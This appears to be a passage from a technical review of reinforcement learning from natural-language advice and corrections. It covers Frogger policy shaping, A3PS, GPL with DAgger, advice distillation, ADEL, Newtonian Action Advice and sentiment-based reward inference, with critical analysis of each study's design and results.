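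When the agent's action probabilities are multiplied by those from the advice, one very small number can cancel a large one. Suppose a state has two possible actions, and the agent has learned to go up with probability 0.9, but the advice gives "up" only 0.001. At τ = 1, the agent goes up about once in 110 visits, so it has few chances to improve its estimate of that action. At τ = 5, it goes up 69% of the time. If τ rises too slowly, bad advice blocks good actions for a long time, and if it rises too fast, the agent loses good advice before using it.

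### The Frogger experiments

Harrison and colleagues wanted to control how often the teacher was wrong, which is hard to do with people, so they simulated the players as well as their sentences. They trained 1,000 simple agents to move just one row forward from random starting points on a training map, because agents that learned the whole crossing might have picked up tricks specific to that map. A grammar then turned each recorded move and its surroundings into a sentence. They built the grammar with the technique Ehsan and colleagues had used to turn players' spoken remarks into rules.

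The two training sets came from the same recorded moves, with random errors in 20% and 40% of the sentences. A short 2018 conference version by Harrison and colleagues contradicts the full paper, giving the chance of incorrect feedback as 60% and 80%. The wording varied a good deal. In the first set, the most common sentence made up 2.2% of the total and the average sentence 0.19%, which implies roughly 530 different sentences.

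The three test maps had obstacles in 25%, 50% and 75% of their spaces. Each came in a deterministic version and a stochastic one, in which moves sometimes didn't work as intended. Agents had 5,000 attempts to learn a deterministic map and 25,000 to learn a stochastic one. The researchers scored the policy after every 100 attempts and averaged the scores over 100 runs.

They compared the two language agents with a plain Q-learner and an observation-based agent. The observation-based agent used ordinary policy shaping and treated the recorded moves as approvals. It had the same recordings as the language agents and its own τ, but no sentences.

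On the deterministic maps, both language agents learned much faster than the other two. They also did better on the stochastic maps. Their lead was largest on the 50% and 75% maps, and on the 50% map they were the only agents whose performance had levelled off by the end of training. The observation-based agent usually beat the plain Q-learner, so the recordings alone were of some use.

The graphs show the best results from several starting values and schedules for τ, so they indicate how well the advice can work once τ is tuned for the map being tested. Its performance with a schedule chosen in advance is unknown. The comparison with the observation-based agent is fairer than the one with the plain Q-learner, because the observation-based agent had the same tuning.

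The agent whose teacher made more errors did better on two of the deterministic maps, those with 25% and 75% obstacles. On the stochastic maps the two agents performed about equally. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted the cleaner sentences, meaning that it had memorised details that did not carry over, and that the extra errors made this harder. They did not test this, which they could have done by limiting memorisation in some other way and checking whether the cleaner set then gave better results. The difference may also be due to chance. They describe one network for each error rate, and the 100 runs repeated the agent's learning, not the network's training, so one network may have happened to turn out better than the other.

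That the method worked despite 40% errors is less surprising, because the errors were random and so were spread over many rules. If there were ten rules, the correct one would still account for 64% of the sentences about a situation and each wrong one for only 4%. A person who confuses left and right makes the same mistake whenever they err, so at a 40% error rate the correct rule would account for 60% of the sentences and a single wrong rule for the other 40%. The experiments did not include consistent mistakes like this.

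Harrison and colleagues conclude that language provides knowledge that an agent cannot get from past observations alone, but the design supports a weaker conclusion. Because the grammar produced each sentence from the recorded states and move, the sentence could not contain any fact missing from the recording. It could, however, add a way of grouping situations. The grammar's rules follow what real players chose to mention, so hundreds of different blocks can share the remark that a car is coming from the left. This may well be why the language agents learned faster. But they also had a neural network, which can generalise to similar blocks by itself, while ordinary policy shaping applies an approval only to the state that earned it. The comparison did not include a network trained to predict the move directly from the block, without any sentences, which would have shown how much of the gain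 came from language.

### Advice from the game screen

Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, replaced the grammar with human explanations and the grid with the image on the screen. Their system, A3PS (Automated Advice Aided Policy Shaping), contains three networks:

- The advice generator looks at the current screen and writes a sentence about it, in the same way that an image-captioning program describes a photograph. It removes the need to search through stored sentences.
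- The advice-driven network takes the screen and the generated sentence, and outputs a score for each action.
- The experience-driven network learns from reward. It sees the last four screens, which show the direction of the cars, and trains by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that changes the policy in small, limited steps.

The first two networks train beforehand on human data and then stay fixed. A typical generated sentence was "moved left get better position next move forward get around tunnel". It lacks common words such as "the" and "to" because Tasrin and colleagues had removed them from the training data.

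A3PS combines the two sets of scores by a weighted sum:

P = softmax( α A_adv + (1 − α) A_exp )

The agent then takes the most probable action. An entry close to zero lowers a sum less than it lowers a product. In the earlier case, with 0.001 for "up" from the advice and 0.9 from experience, a weight of α = 0.4 on the advice gives "up" a total of 0.54 and the alternative 0.46, so the agent goes up. But advice that favors no action no longer cancels out, and its share of the weight dilutes what the agent has learned. Tasrin and colleagues lowered α in steps, and for the last 4,500 of 10,500 attempts the agent acted only on its own experience.

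Tasrin and colleagues trained the agent under two scoring rules and compared it with the experience-driven network by itself. The first rule gave 400 points for reaching the far side and smaller rewards along the way, such as 10 for reaching a row for the first time and 100 for getting past a tunnel that blocked the middle row. The agent with advice quickly learned a decent policy, while the agent without it struggled for about 3,000 attempts and caught up only later. The second rule gave 400 points for finishing, took away 20 for dying, and scored nothing else. The agent without advice then learned to stand still, since that lost no points. They report that advice improved learning considerably here too.

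A3PS shows that explanations from real people can be good enough to train an adviser. But like the earlier study, it leaves open whether the language itself helps. The advice generator and the advice-driven network both see the screen, so the generated sentence adds no information beyond what is in the image. The training data also include the move each person made. An adviser that copied those moves and ignored the words might have helped just as much, but Tasrin and colleagues did not test one. Unlike Harrison and colleagues, they also did not test on separate maps.

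The explanations came from a collection described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019). Sixty people recruited online played Frogger, and the game paused for ten seconds after each move while they explained it aloud. A speech-recognition program transcribed the explanations, and the players could correct the transcripts. A3PS used 1,935 of these explanations. They contain mistakes that would not occur in sentences generated from a grammar. For example, a network trained on the collection produced a sentence about jumping off "if the law goes to the right of the screen", where the player presumably said "log". Still, the explanations matched the situations well enough for the network to learn from them. When 128 people rated its explanations of Frogger moves, they preferred them to human explanations picked at random from the collection.

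### Letting the adviser's uncertainty set the weight

Both τ and α follow a timetable that applies to every state, although an adviser may be reliable in one state and hopeless in another. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, based the weight on how uncertain the adviser is in the current state:

P(a) = (1 − H) P_adv(a) + H P_agent(a)

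H is the entropy of the advice, which measures how evenly the advice is spread over the actions. It is scaled from 0 (certainty) to 1 (no preference). For the advice 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, H is 0.73, so the agent would give the advice a weight of only 0.27. The agent's own probabilities would change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17.

The researchers trained the language model BERT, which served as the adviser, to name the best move from a written description of a small grid. The description gave coordinates for the agent, a key, a locked door and a goal. To estimate H, they ran BERT several times with different parts of the network randomly switched off and averaged the answers. Averaging reduces an overconfident model's apparent certainty where its answers depend on which parts are active.

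The area under the reward curve, which is higher when an agent learns quickly and performs well at the end, was 4,319 with uncertainty weighting, 2,978 when the weight on the advice fell steadily to zero, and 938 with no advice. Switching off parts of the network contributed little, since a single ordinary run of BERT reached 4,240. When the weight fell steadily, reward dropped as training went on, which suggests that the agent had relied on the adviser without learning the task. Uncertainty weighting avoids this drop partly because a confident adviser keeps most of the weight until training ends.

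A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026), shows the same thing more clearly. The team trained BERT on routes from a path-finding program until it matched the program's moves 99% of the time. On a 4×4 grid, the combined system succeeded in 999 of 1,000 training attempts. The early successes must have come from the adviser, because the agent's own policy changed only once every 50 attempts. On an 8×8 grid, the system succeeded 99.7% of the time, while the version that steadily faded out the adviser succeeded once in 1,000 attempts. The weighting alone can't easily explain this gap, because the fade-out version also began with the adviser in full control. Both studies used a single random seed for each condition, so small differences between conditions mean little.

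### Generated sentences and human ones

The Frogger results show that going from a sentence to a block, then to action probabilities, and then to a policy works on new maps of the same game if the sentences follow regular rules and the errors are random.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) found that most studies used text generated from simple grammars, because it was easy to obtain and limited the difficulty of the problem. The direct tests of whether systems trained this way can handle language from people concern instructions instead of feedback. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), agents trained on template commands adapted poorly to commands that people typed, though a pretrained language model raised their success well above chance.

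Larger models have not removed the gap. Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), in *From Templates to Natural Language*, trained language models on template instructions for arranging coloured parts on a grid, then gave them instructions written by people. The best model built 78% of the simple boards correctly, compared with 98% for people. On boards with repeated patterns, it built 15% correctly, compared with 76% for people. Repetition lets a writer use shortcuts and makes it less clear which part a phrase refers to. Wording affects even models that were not trained on the templates. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that rephrasing the goals in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, lowered the success rates of five prompted agents by 21% to 46%, in one case from 54% to 29%.

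The Frogger agent is less exposed to this problem than an agent that takes commands, since it reads no new sentences while playing and only looks up old ones. Unfamiliar wording would cause trouble earlier, when the network learns from about 1,400 remarks that people phrased freely. A3PS suggests that a collection of about that size can be enough, at least when the game pauses after every move to collect an explanation of it.

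That pause also hides a difficulty, because people normally explain an action as part of a longer plan, as Harrison and colleagues point out. "I'm waiting for the second truck so I can cross both lanes at once" covers several moves, and the second truck may be outside the 3×3 block, so the network would have nothing to connect those words to. A game or robot task with continuous movement doesn't even have a clear list of separate actions for each sentence to describe.

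## Simulated teachers who correct the agent after each attempt

The sentences that trained the Frogger advisers described other players' moves, and nobody commented on what the learning agent itself did. A correction such as "enter the blue room" responds to one particular attempt, and the agent has to work out from it what to do differently next time. Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, trained a policy to do this. Their method, guided policies with language (GPL), gives the policy its past attempts and the teacher's corrections as extra inputs:

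P(a | s, instruction, past attempts, past corrections)

The network trains on many tasks, with several attempts and corrections for each. On a new task, its weights stay fixed, and its behaviour changes between attempts only because its input has grown. This is a form of meta-learning, in which slow training on many tasks produces a network that can learn a new one from a few sentences.

### Three modules

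The instruction module turns the words of the instruction into vectors and passes them through a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to each pair of neighbouring words. The result is a single vector for the whole instruction.

The correction module does the same for each correction. It also summarises the attempt that prompted the correction, using only a few of the states the agent passed through (every 25th state of a 100-step attempt, in one task). A small network combines the two summaries, and the module averages the results over all n attempts so far:

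z = (1/n) Σ_i MLP( attempt_i , correction_i )

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network of a few layers. The policy module then concatenates z with the instruction vector and the current state, and computes the action probabilities from them.

Averaging lets the network accept any number of corrections, but it discards their order. If "enter the blue room" is encoded as (1, 0) and "enter the purple room" as (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) whichever came first. The policy needs other evidence to determine which correction still applies, such as whether the agent is already carrying the object it went to the blue room to fetch. Each correction's weight also shrinks as more arrive, falling to one fifth after five corrections.

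### Why the expert labels the learner's own states

To train this network, Co-Reyes and colleagues needed the right action for each state. An expert's demonstrations could supply these actions, but a network that learns to copy them can make mistakes that lead to more mistakes, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the network picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it hasn't learned what to do and may keep making mistakes. Over T steps, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average. At ε = 0.001 and T = 100 that is 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake had no effect on later ones. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes the same problem in language-model agents that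 learn from demonstrations.

The solution by Ross and colleagues is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. That policy performs the task itself. The expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

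After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve on all the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and this bound grows in proportion to T, but if a mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

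Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which a person served as the expert and the kart could fall off the track. An agent trained to copy the person's laps did not improve when given more of them, because they were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from an error. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

GPL adds corrections to this loop. For each training task, the current policy makes an attempt, a program writes a correction, and an expert policy labels every state in the attempt. The training set stores each label with the instruction and all earlier attempts and corrections. The policy then tries again with the new correction in its input, up to a fixed number of attempts. After going through all the tasks, the policy trains on everything collected so far, and the process repeats. Because the attempts come from the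 policy itself, it learns to correct the mistakes it tends to make.

### Rooms and blocks

Co-Reyes and colleagues tried GPL on two simulated tasks. One takes place in a building with six rooms, each behind a door of a different colour. An instruction such as "Move green triangle to green square" doesn't include locations, and the agent sees only the 7×7 grid around it and nothing behind walls or closed doors. The task has five subgoals: enter the room with the triangle, pick it up, leave, enter the room with the square, and go to the square. After each attempt, a program names the earliest subgoal the agent failed to complete. The score is the fraction of subgoals completed. No test task had the same list of subgoals as a training task.

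In the other task, a robot gripper pushes one of three blocks to a target among five fixed blocks. The instruction names the block to push and a fixed block near the target, but doesn't give the exact spot. Corrections give a direction ("Move a little left"), a position relative to another block ("Move closer to the pink block") or the name of the block to push. A score of 0.8 means the agent brought the block 80% closer to the target than it was at the start.

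| Corrections received | Six rooms | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Full information at the start, no corrections | 0.73 | 0.96 |

In the six-room task, a score of 0.46 corresponds to 2.3 completed subgoals, although the agent had been told about only one. "Enter the blue room" gives the agent the fact it was missing, and the instruction is then enough for it to find the triangle and carry it out of the room. The only other thing the agent needs to know is where the square is, so two corrections could in principle be enough for a perfect score. The actual score of 0.65 shows that the agent often failed to use what it had been told.

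Full information meant all five subgoals in the six-room task and the target's exact coordinates in the other task. Co-Reyes and colleagues say that GPL overtook the agent with the full list of subgoals while using less information. GPL did use less on the average task, but five corrections can name all five subgoals. The corrections also address the agent's own mistakes and come with five practice attempts. The comparison does suggest that one step at a time is easier for a network to use than a long list.

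With ten corrections, twice as many as in training, the scores reached 0.86 and 0.95. GPL also worked with some unfamiliar objects. When training included other triangles and other green objects but never a green triangle, its six-room score after five corrections was 0.75, compared with 0.57 and 0.62 for two networks that had the full list.

### What the agent used

In the six-room task, the agent scored 0.82 after five corrections when given the full input. Removing the instruction lowered the score only to 0.79, since the corrections repeat most of what the instruction contains. Removing the past attempts lowered it to 0.77. With only the latest correction, the score was 0.63, because the agent forgot earlier steps and undid its own progress.

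The small effect of past attempts is easy to explain here, because "enter the blue room" means the same thing whatever the agent did before. To follow "move a little left", however, the agent has to know where it went last time. Co-Reyes and colleagues did not repeat the test with the blocks, so the results don't show how well GPL handles the harder part of the problem, which is interpreting a correction in light of the attempt it refers to.

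The corrections also varied in how informative they were. After five yes/no corrections, such as "you are in the wrong room", the agent scored 0.09, hardly better than with no correction. It scored 0.56 with compass directions such as "goal room is southwest" and 0.82 with named subgoals. A direction can fit more than one room, and the agent still has to find the right door.

Another version replaced the teacher's sentence with the total reward for the attempt. This version did poorly in the six-room task and reasonably well in the block task. The reward formulas suggest why. In the block task, the reward at each step depends on how far the gripper is from the block and the block from the target, so comparing the totals of two attempts shows which one came closer. In the six-room task, most of the total comes from a bonus of 100 for each completed subgoal, so the total shows how far the agent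 got but gives little information about which door to try next.

Learning each new task from reward alone took more than 1,000 attempts to match the level GPL reached in about five, though it eventually scored higher than GPL. Pretraining on the other tasks reduced the number of attempts, but not below 1,000.

The figure of five excludes the work needed for training. Co-Reyes and colleagues wrote a reward function for each domain and used it to train near-optimal experts by reinforcement learning for all 1,700 training tasks in the six rooms and all 750 with the blocks. They also needed a program that could evaluate any attempt and generate a suitable correction from a handwritten grammar. It generated 51,000 corrections for the rooms and 33,750 for the blocks. GPL moves most of the work from the new task to the training tasks, which makes sense if there will be many new tasks of the same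 kind. It has not been shown to work with corrections from people.

### Advice that the agent learns to do without

A GPL agent needs corrections in its input every time it performs the task. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) split the process into three phases to build an agent that could eventually work alone.

In the grounding phase, the agent learns to follow advice through reinforcement learning on simple tasks, with a reward for doing what the advice says. This produces a policy q(a | s, g, c), where g is the task and c is the current advice. Simple advice, such as which action to take next, is quick to learn this way, but abstract advice can be very slow. Watkins and colleagues therefore use simple advice to teach abstract advice. A scripted coach gives the agent both "turn left" and "open the red door". The agent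 follows "turn left", which it already understands, and a second policy learns to produce the same actions from "open the red door".

In the improvement phase, the coach guides the agent through a new task, and the system records what the agent does. A separate policy π, which never sees the advice, learns to reproduce those actions by maximising

Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t, g)

This is distillation: π learns to do without advice what q did with it. In the evaluation phase, π performs the task by itself.

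The coach can also give advice after an attempt. π first acts without help, and the coach adds advice at several points in the recording. The advice-following policy q then uses this advice to label each state with the action the agent should have taken, and π trains on those actions. This is DAgger with q in place of the expert, so nobody has to name the right action at each step. This method did at least as well as live advice in two kinds of maze, but worse in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and objects.

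The advice in the maze experiments consisted of directions and coordinates. Only the BabyAI experiments used sentences, which a program wrote. In the conference version of *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, agents that had learned from these sentences completed between 10% and 54% of attempts in seven test settings. In five of the seven, they did better than agents that copied perfect demonstrations. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and Watkins and colleagues later acknowledged a plotting error in an earlier version of the paper, so small differences deserve little weight.

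The main measure is the "advice unit", which counts each reward, demonstrated action or piece of advice as one. In the simpler mazes, with the best form of advice, advice distillation needed an eighth as many units as demonstrations did, and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning. These totals include the grounding phase, and after four new mazes the units saved had made up for those used in grounding. But the measure counts a sentence the same as a single reward, which a program can often supply without human effort. With enough training, reinforcement learning also came close to perfect performance in two mazes for a four-legged robot, while advice distillation levelled off below that.

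In one trial, researchers from the same university replaced the scripted coach and clicked on the screen to show the agent where to go. After 30 minutes of coaching in BabyAI, the agents did slightly worse on average than agents that learned from 30 minutes of demonstrations. Some coaches found the clicking awkward. The trial had only three agents per condition in BabyAI and two in the robot maze, too few to show which method is better.

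Grounding often worked poorly. About half of the BabyAI policies for abstract advice performed poorly in the test settings until they had further training. Watkins and colleagues suggest that other features of the scene can interfere. An agent that hears "open the door" mainly when a door is in front of it can learn to open doors without using the sentence. Large robot policies that ignore their instructions have much the same problem.

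### Descriptions of what the agent did

Corrections and advice both require a teacher who knows what the agent should do. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. In its method, ADEL, the agent is given a request, makes an attempt, and receives only a description of what it did.

Suppose the request is "turn right, walk to the kitchen" and the agent ends up in the bedroom. The teacher describes the attempt as "turn right, walk to the bedroom". Because the failed attempt correctly carries out this description, the system stores it under the description and trains the policy to produce those actions when it receives that sentence as a request. From this example, the agent can learn something about "turn right" and "walk to" that will help it reach the kitchen later.

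*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) had already used a teacher's sentences to relabel failed attempts as successes at a different goal. It did so within reinforcement learning, whereas ADEL trains without rewards, using only pairs of descriptions and attempts.

Relabelling works only if the attempts are worth describing. An untrained agent wanders about, and descriptions of wandering don't resemble anything people ask for. ADEL therefore draws its attempts from a mixture:

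P(attempt) = λ P_plausible(attempt) + (1 − λ) P_agent(attempt | request)

In a navigation task, the plausible attempts were random shortest paths through the building. Plausible attempts ensure that early descriptions make sense, while the agent's own attempts gradually move the descriptions closer to the requests. Combining the two worked best in both tasks tested. In navigation, the agent succeeded 32% of the time with λ = 0.5, 29% with plausible attempts alone, and never with its own attempts alone. In a word-editing task, the success rates were 88%, 56% and 0.2%.

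The navigation task used photographs of real houses and requests written by people, and an attempt succeeded if it ended within three metres of the goal. In the word task, the agent had to turn a request such as "replace all n with c" into a regular expression, a compact code for editing text. Nguyen and colleagues compared ADEL with DAgger and with reinforcement learning from a single reward at the end of each attempt:

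| Training method | Navigation success | Word-editing success |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger (expert actions) | 32.0% | 93.0% |
| ADEL (descriptions) | 31.9% | 89.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (better of two rewards) | 20.5% | 0% |

ADEL came close to DAgger but took longer to learn. To reach 30% on a navigation validation set, it needed about 406,000 descriptions, while DAgger needed about 45,000 demonstrations.

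The teacher was again a program, which Nguyen and colleagues trained on people's requests paired with correct paths so that it could write a request-like sentence for any path. When the agent's path came close enough to the correct one, the program returned one of the original human requests instead. It therefore used the correct path to decide when to give its best descriptions, which a person only describing the agent's path would not do. This probably made learning easier.

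A description can also be accurate for one word but misleading about the agent's code. If the agent changes "embolden" to "emboldec", the teacher could say it replaced every n with c or replaced the last letter with c, but only one of these matches the code. The simulated teacher avoided most such errors by looking at several words at once. For example, seeing the same code change "now" to "cow" rules out the second description.

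Nguyen and colleagues also proved that a version of ADEL converges for tasks with a single action. They assume unlimited data in each training round, a network able to represent the right policy, and a teacher whose descriptions match the way people phrase requests. After t rounds, the distance between the correct distribution over actions and the average of the learned ones is at most

(1/σ) √( 2 ln|A| / t )

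where |A| is the number of actions and σ, the smallest singular value of a matrix of description probabilities, measures how well descriptions tell actions apart. Take two actions and two sentences, and suppose people use each sentence for its usual action 80% of the time. Then σ is 0.6, and the bound after 100 rounds is about 0.20. If they use it correctly only 55% of the time, σ is 0.1 and the same bound takes 3,600 rounds. At 50%, σ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

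### What each teacher has to know

| Method | The teacher supplies | The teacher must know | Training also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | What to change or do next | The goal, and where the attempt fell short | Rewards and a near-optimal expert for the training tasks |
| Advice distillation | Directions, waypoints or subgoals | A way to reach the goal | Rewards for following advice |
| ADEL | A description of the attempt | What the agent did, in the language of requests | A source of plausible attempts |

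Once the system understands the teacher's messages, none of the three needs a teacher who can operate the agent. Someone who has never written a regular expression could still describe what one did to a word. ADEL requires the least of the teacher, since even a person who doesn't know the way to the kitchen can say that the agent went to the bedroom. But such a person can't help the agent reach useful behaviour sooner, so the agent has to find it by chance.

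GPL used 51,000 corrections for the six rooms, and ADEL used 406,000 descriptions. At ten seconds per message, a person would need about 140 hours to provide GPL's corrections and more than 1,100 hours to provide ADEL's descriptions. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but both totals are far more than most human teachers would tolerate. Watkins and colleagues needed only half an hour from each person because a program had already taught the agent what the advice meant.

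## Human teachers giving spoken advice and open-ended comments

Unlike a program that writes corrections, people can get bored or annoyed when an agent ignores them, and they may not teach it much as a result. Krening and Feigh (2019) designed the method in *Newtonian Action Advice* with this in mind. A person watches the agent and says "right" or "down", and the agent immediately moves that way and keeps going for several steps.

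### A direction that lasts

The name comes from a comparison with physics. Advice pushes the agent the way one might push a child on roller skates, and "friction" gradually brings the child to a stop. In the algorithm, friction comes down to a single number S, the number of steps for which a piece of advice lasts:

S = Δt × U

U is the number of steps the agent takes per second, and Δt is the number of seconds the designer wants between pieces of advice. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with a Δt of 2 to 8 seconds. If the agent takes two steps per second and Δt is four seconds, S is 8.

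The agent picks each action by the first of these rules that applies:

1. If the latest advice has not run out, follow it. Also store it for the current state, unless that state already has advice.
2. If the state has stored advice from earlier, follow that.
3. Otherwise, use Q-learning.

New advice replaces whatever the agent had stored for its current state, so a teacher can change their mind. But the agent's own experience never overrides the teacher's advice, whereas in policy shaping the agent weighs one against the other.

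The difference matters when the teacher wants something that the score doesn't reward. In the test game, Radiation World, the agent has to find an injured person and take them to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak. With S set to 5, a simulated teacher needed only the words "down" and "right" to guide the agent along a route next to the radiation, which took 10 steps and scored 102 points. With four words, the teacher guided it along a more cautious route, which took 12 steps and scored 100 points, and the agent kept to it. An agent that used the advice only to speed up its learning could eventually return to the shorter route, leaving the teacher unsure why it no longer followed the advice.

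Letting advice persist can also get the agent stuck. Suppose the teacher says "right" when a wall is three squares away. The agent reaches the wall, pushes against it for the remaining two steps, and stores "right" for that square. From then on, rule 2 keeps it pushing there until somebody speaks. When a simulated teacher gave advice at a random 20% of steps, agents with S = 5 started out better than agents with S = 1 but ended up worse, because they spent so long walking into walls. Krening and Feigh point out that a person would notice and say "down". If they had trusted the simulation, they might have rejected a setting that works well with people.

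Krening and Feigh also ran a simulated comparison with policy shaping. Both agents' teachers used the same table of correct moves, but the policy-shaping teacher could only approve or disapprove of the move the agent had just made. The policy-shaping agent learned more slowly with feedback on 98% of steps than the Newtonian Action Advice agent did with a direction on 20%. Krening and Feigh call the two kinds of input equivalent, but a direction can tell the agent more. If one of four moves is right, a direction identifies it, while "wrong" leaves three to choose from.

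### What the teachers noticed

Krening and Feigh then had 24 people, aged 18 to 62, train both agents by voice. Half started with one agent and half with the other. None were machine-learning experts, and they included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran (Krening and Feigh, 2018, a preprint of the same study). With Newtonian Action Advice, people could use only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". With policy shaping, they could praise or criticise in any words they liked, such as "That's great" or "You're wasting time". A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews then sorted the remarks into positive and negative.

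The agent that took directions earned more reward (p < 0.001) and needed less training time. People found it less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent, clearer about how it used their input, quicker to respond and better at doing what they intended. The number of remarks people made did not differ significantly between the two agents.

The two agents differed, though, both in what people said to them and in how they used it, so we can't tell from the results how much of the advantage came from persistence and how much from being able to name an action. Misread sentiment could also hurt only policy shaping. The participants' own explanations help a little. They were frustrated by feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, a complicated way of giving instructions, and waiting for a response. They did not mention reward or training time, which are what a simulation measures.

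*Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) tested some of these factors separately. In two experiments with 24 and 30 people, participants used arrow keys to guide agents through a maze they could only partly see. One agent followed each piece of advice for five steps and another for one step. A third followed it with 60% probability, and a fourth waited two seconds before acting. People rated the unreliable agent worst on every measure. The one-step agent earned the most reward, so persistence doesn't seem to be what makes directions effective, although the five-step agent also used a different learning algorithm from the others, which makes that comparison less certain. Persistence didn't always save effort either, perhaps because people interrupted the five steps to turn the agent. In the first experiment,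 participants gave less advice to most of the agents they met later in the session. The researchers attributed this decline, which a simulated teacher would not have shown either, to tiredness or loss of interest.

### Splitting a comment into a sentiment and a target

Restricting teachers to four words excludes most of what people say when they teach. In their collecting game, Sumers and colleagues let teachers type anything and tried to infer the teacher's whole reward function from the messages.

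Each level of the game has 20 objects, five in each corner. The learner has eight seconds to steer a robot to collect objects, which is only enough time to reach one corner. Objects are worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner sees only their colours and shapes, but the teacher also sees their values. Colour determines whether an object is good or bad, and shape determines by how much. What each colour and shape means differs between teachers, and every level has a new layout.

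The system splits each comment into a sentiment ζ, which is a number, and a target f, a list of the features that the comment is about:

| Kind of comment | Example | Sentiment | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative (critique) | "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | Features of everything collected in the last attempt |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | +17 | Features of the objects in that corner |
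| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | −16 | Yellow |

Sumers and colleagues measured sentiment with VADER, an off-the-shelf program built for social media posts, and multiplied its score, which ranges from −1 to 1, by 30. To find the target, their system first uses a classifier trained on 685 hand-labelled comments to decide which of the three kinds a comment is. For imperative and descriptive comments, it then searches the text for names of corners, or for colours and shapes, including synonyms such as "magenta" for pink. The system scales the entries of f to add up to 1, so that a comment about many objects counts no more than a comment about one.

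The learner then assumes that the sentiment reflects the value of the target, plus some noise:

ζ = f · w + noise

Here w is the list of reward weights, one per feature. This is ordinary linear regression, with sentiments as the measurements. The learner starts with a guess for each weight and uses Bayes' rule to revise it after every comment.

### How much one remark changes

At the start, the learner's belief about each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25. That puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10, the range of values players saw in practice. The noise has a variance of 0.5. Suppose the teacher says something positive about pink squares, with a sentiment of 15, and treat "pink square" as one feature. The new variance and mean are

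variance = 1 / ( 1/25 + 1/0.5 ) = 1 / 2.04 ≈ 0.49

mean = 0.49 × ( 0/25 + 15/0.5 ) ≈ 14.7

One remark has reduced the standard deviation from 5 to 0.7. The learner now assigns nearly all its probability to pink squares being worth between 13 and 16 points, although nothing in the game is worth more than 10. The overestimate itself does little harm, because the learner only has to rank the objects, and doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking.

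The learner's confidence is more of a worry. Before each attempt, it draws a set of weights at random from its beliefs and takes the best route under those weights. It therefore tries alternatives because its beliefs are spread out, and one remark leaves hardly any spread for the feature concerned. If the remark was sarcastic, or VADER scored it wrongly, the learner will act on the mistake until the teacher objects. If the teacher then objects with a sentiment of −15, the mean returns to 0 but the variance falls again, to 0.25. After two contradictory remarks, the learner is more confident than it was after one, and now believes that pink squares are worth nothing. This happens because the variance in this formula depends on how many remarks there have been and what they were about, but not on whether they agree.

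Sumers and colleagues chose the noise variance by trying different values, so trusting the teachers heavily evidently worked well in this game. That makes sense, since the teachers could see the true values and had little reason to mislead anyone, but so much trust would be a risky default elsewhere.

Critique rightly leaves the learner less certain than description does. Suppose the robot collects equal numbers of pink squares and yellow circles, and the teacher says "good job" with the same sentiment of 15. Then f is one half for each feature. Both means rise to 14.4, but each variance falls only to about 13 (a standard deviation of 3.6). The learner estimates the average of the two values about as precisely as it estimated the value of pink squares before, but it can't determine which feature earned the praise. If a later comment lowers its estimate for yellow circles, its estimate for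 pink squares rises.

### What people said to each other

Sumers and colleagues first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten levels each. Critique was the most common comment in these games, and imperatives were rare.

The teachers seem to have moved from description to critique in response to how the learner was doing, because the trend reversed on level 6, where the learners happened to score badly. That reversal is harder to explain if teachers were just getting tired of typing and chose "nice" because it is shorter than an explanation of what triangles are worth.

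Sumers and colleagues kept in their data games where the learner ignored the teacher, who grew frustrated, and games where the teacher misunderstood the task or sent irrelevant messages.

### Three artificial learners

The literal learner applies the regression exactly as above. It misinterprets remarks such as "pink circles", which teachers often sent as complete messages. VADER finds no sentiment in those words, so ζ is 0. The formula then gives a confident estimate that pink circles are worth nothing, even though the teacher was recommending them.

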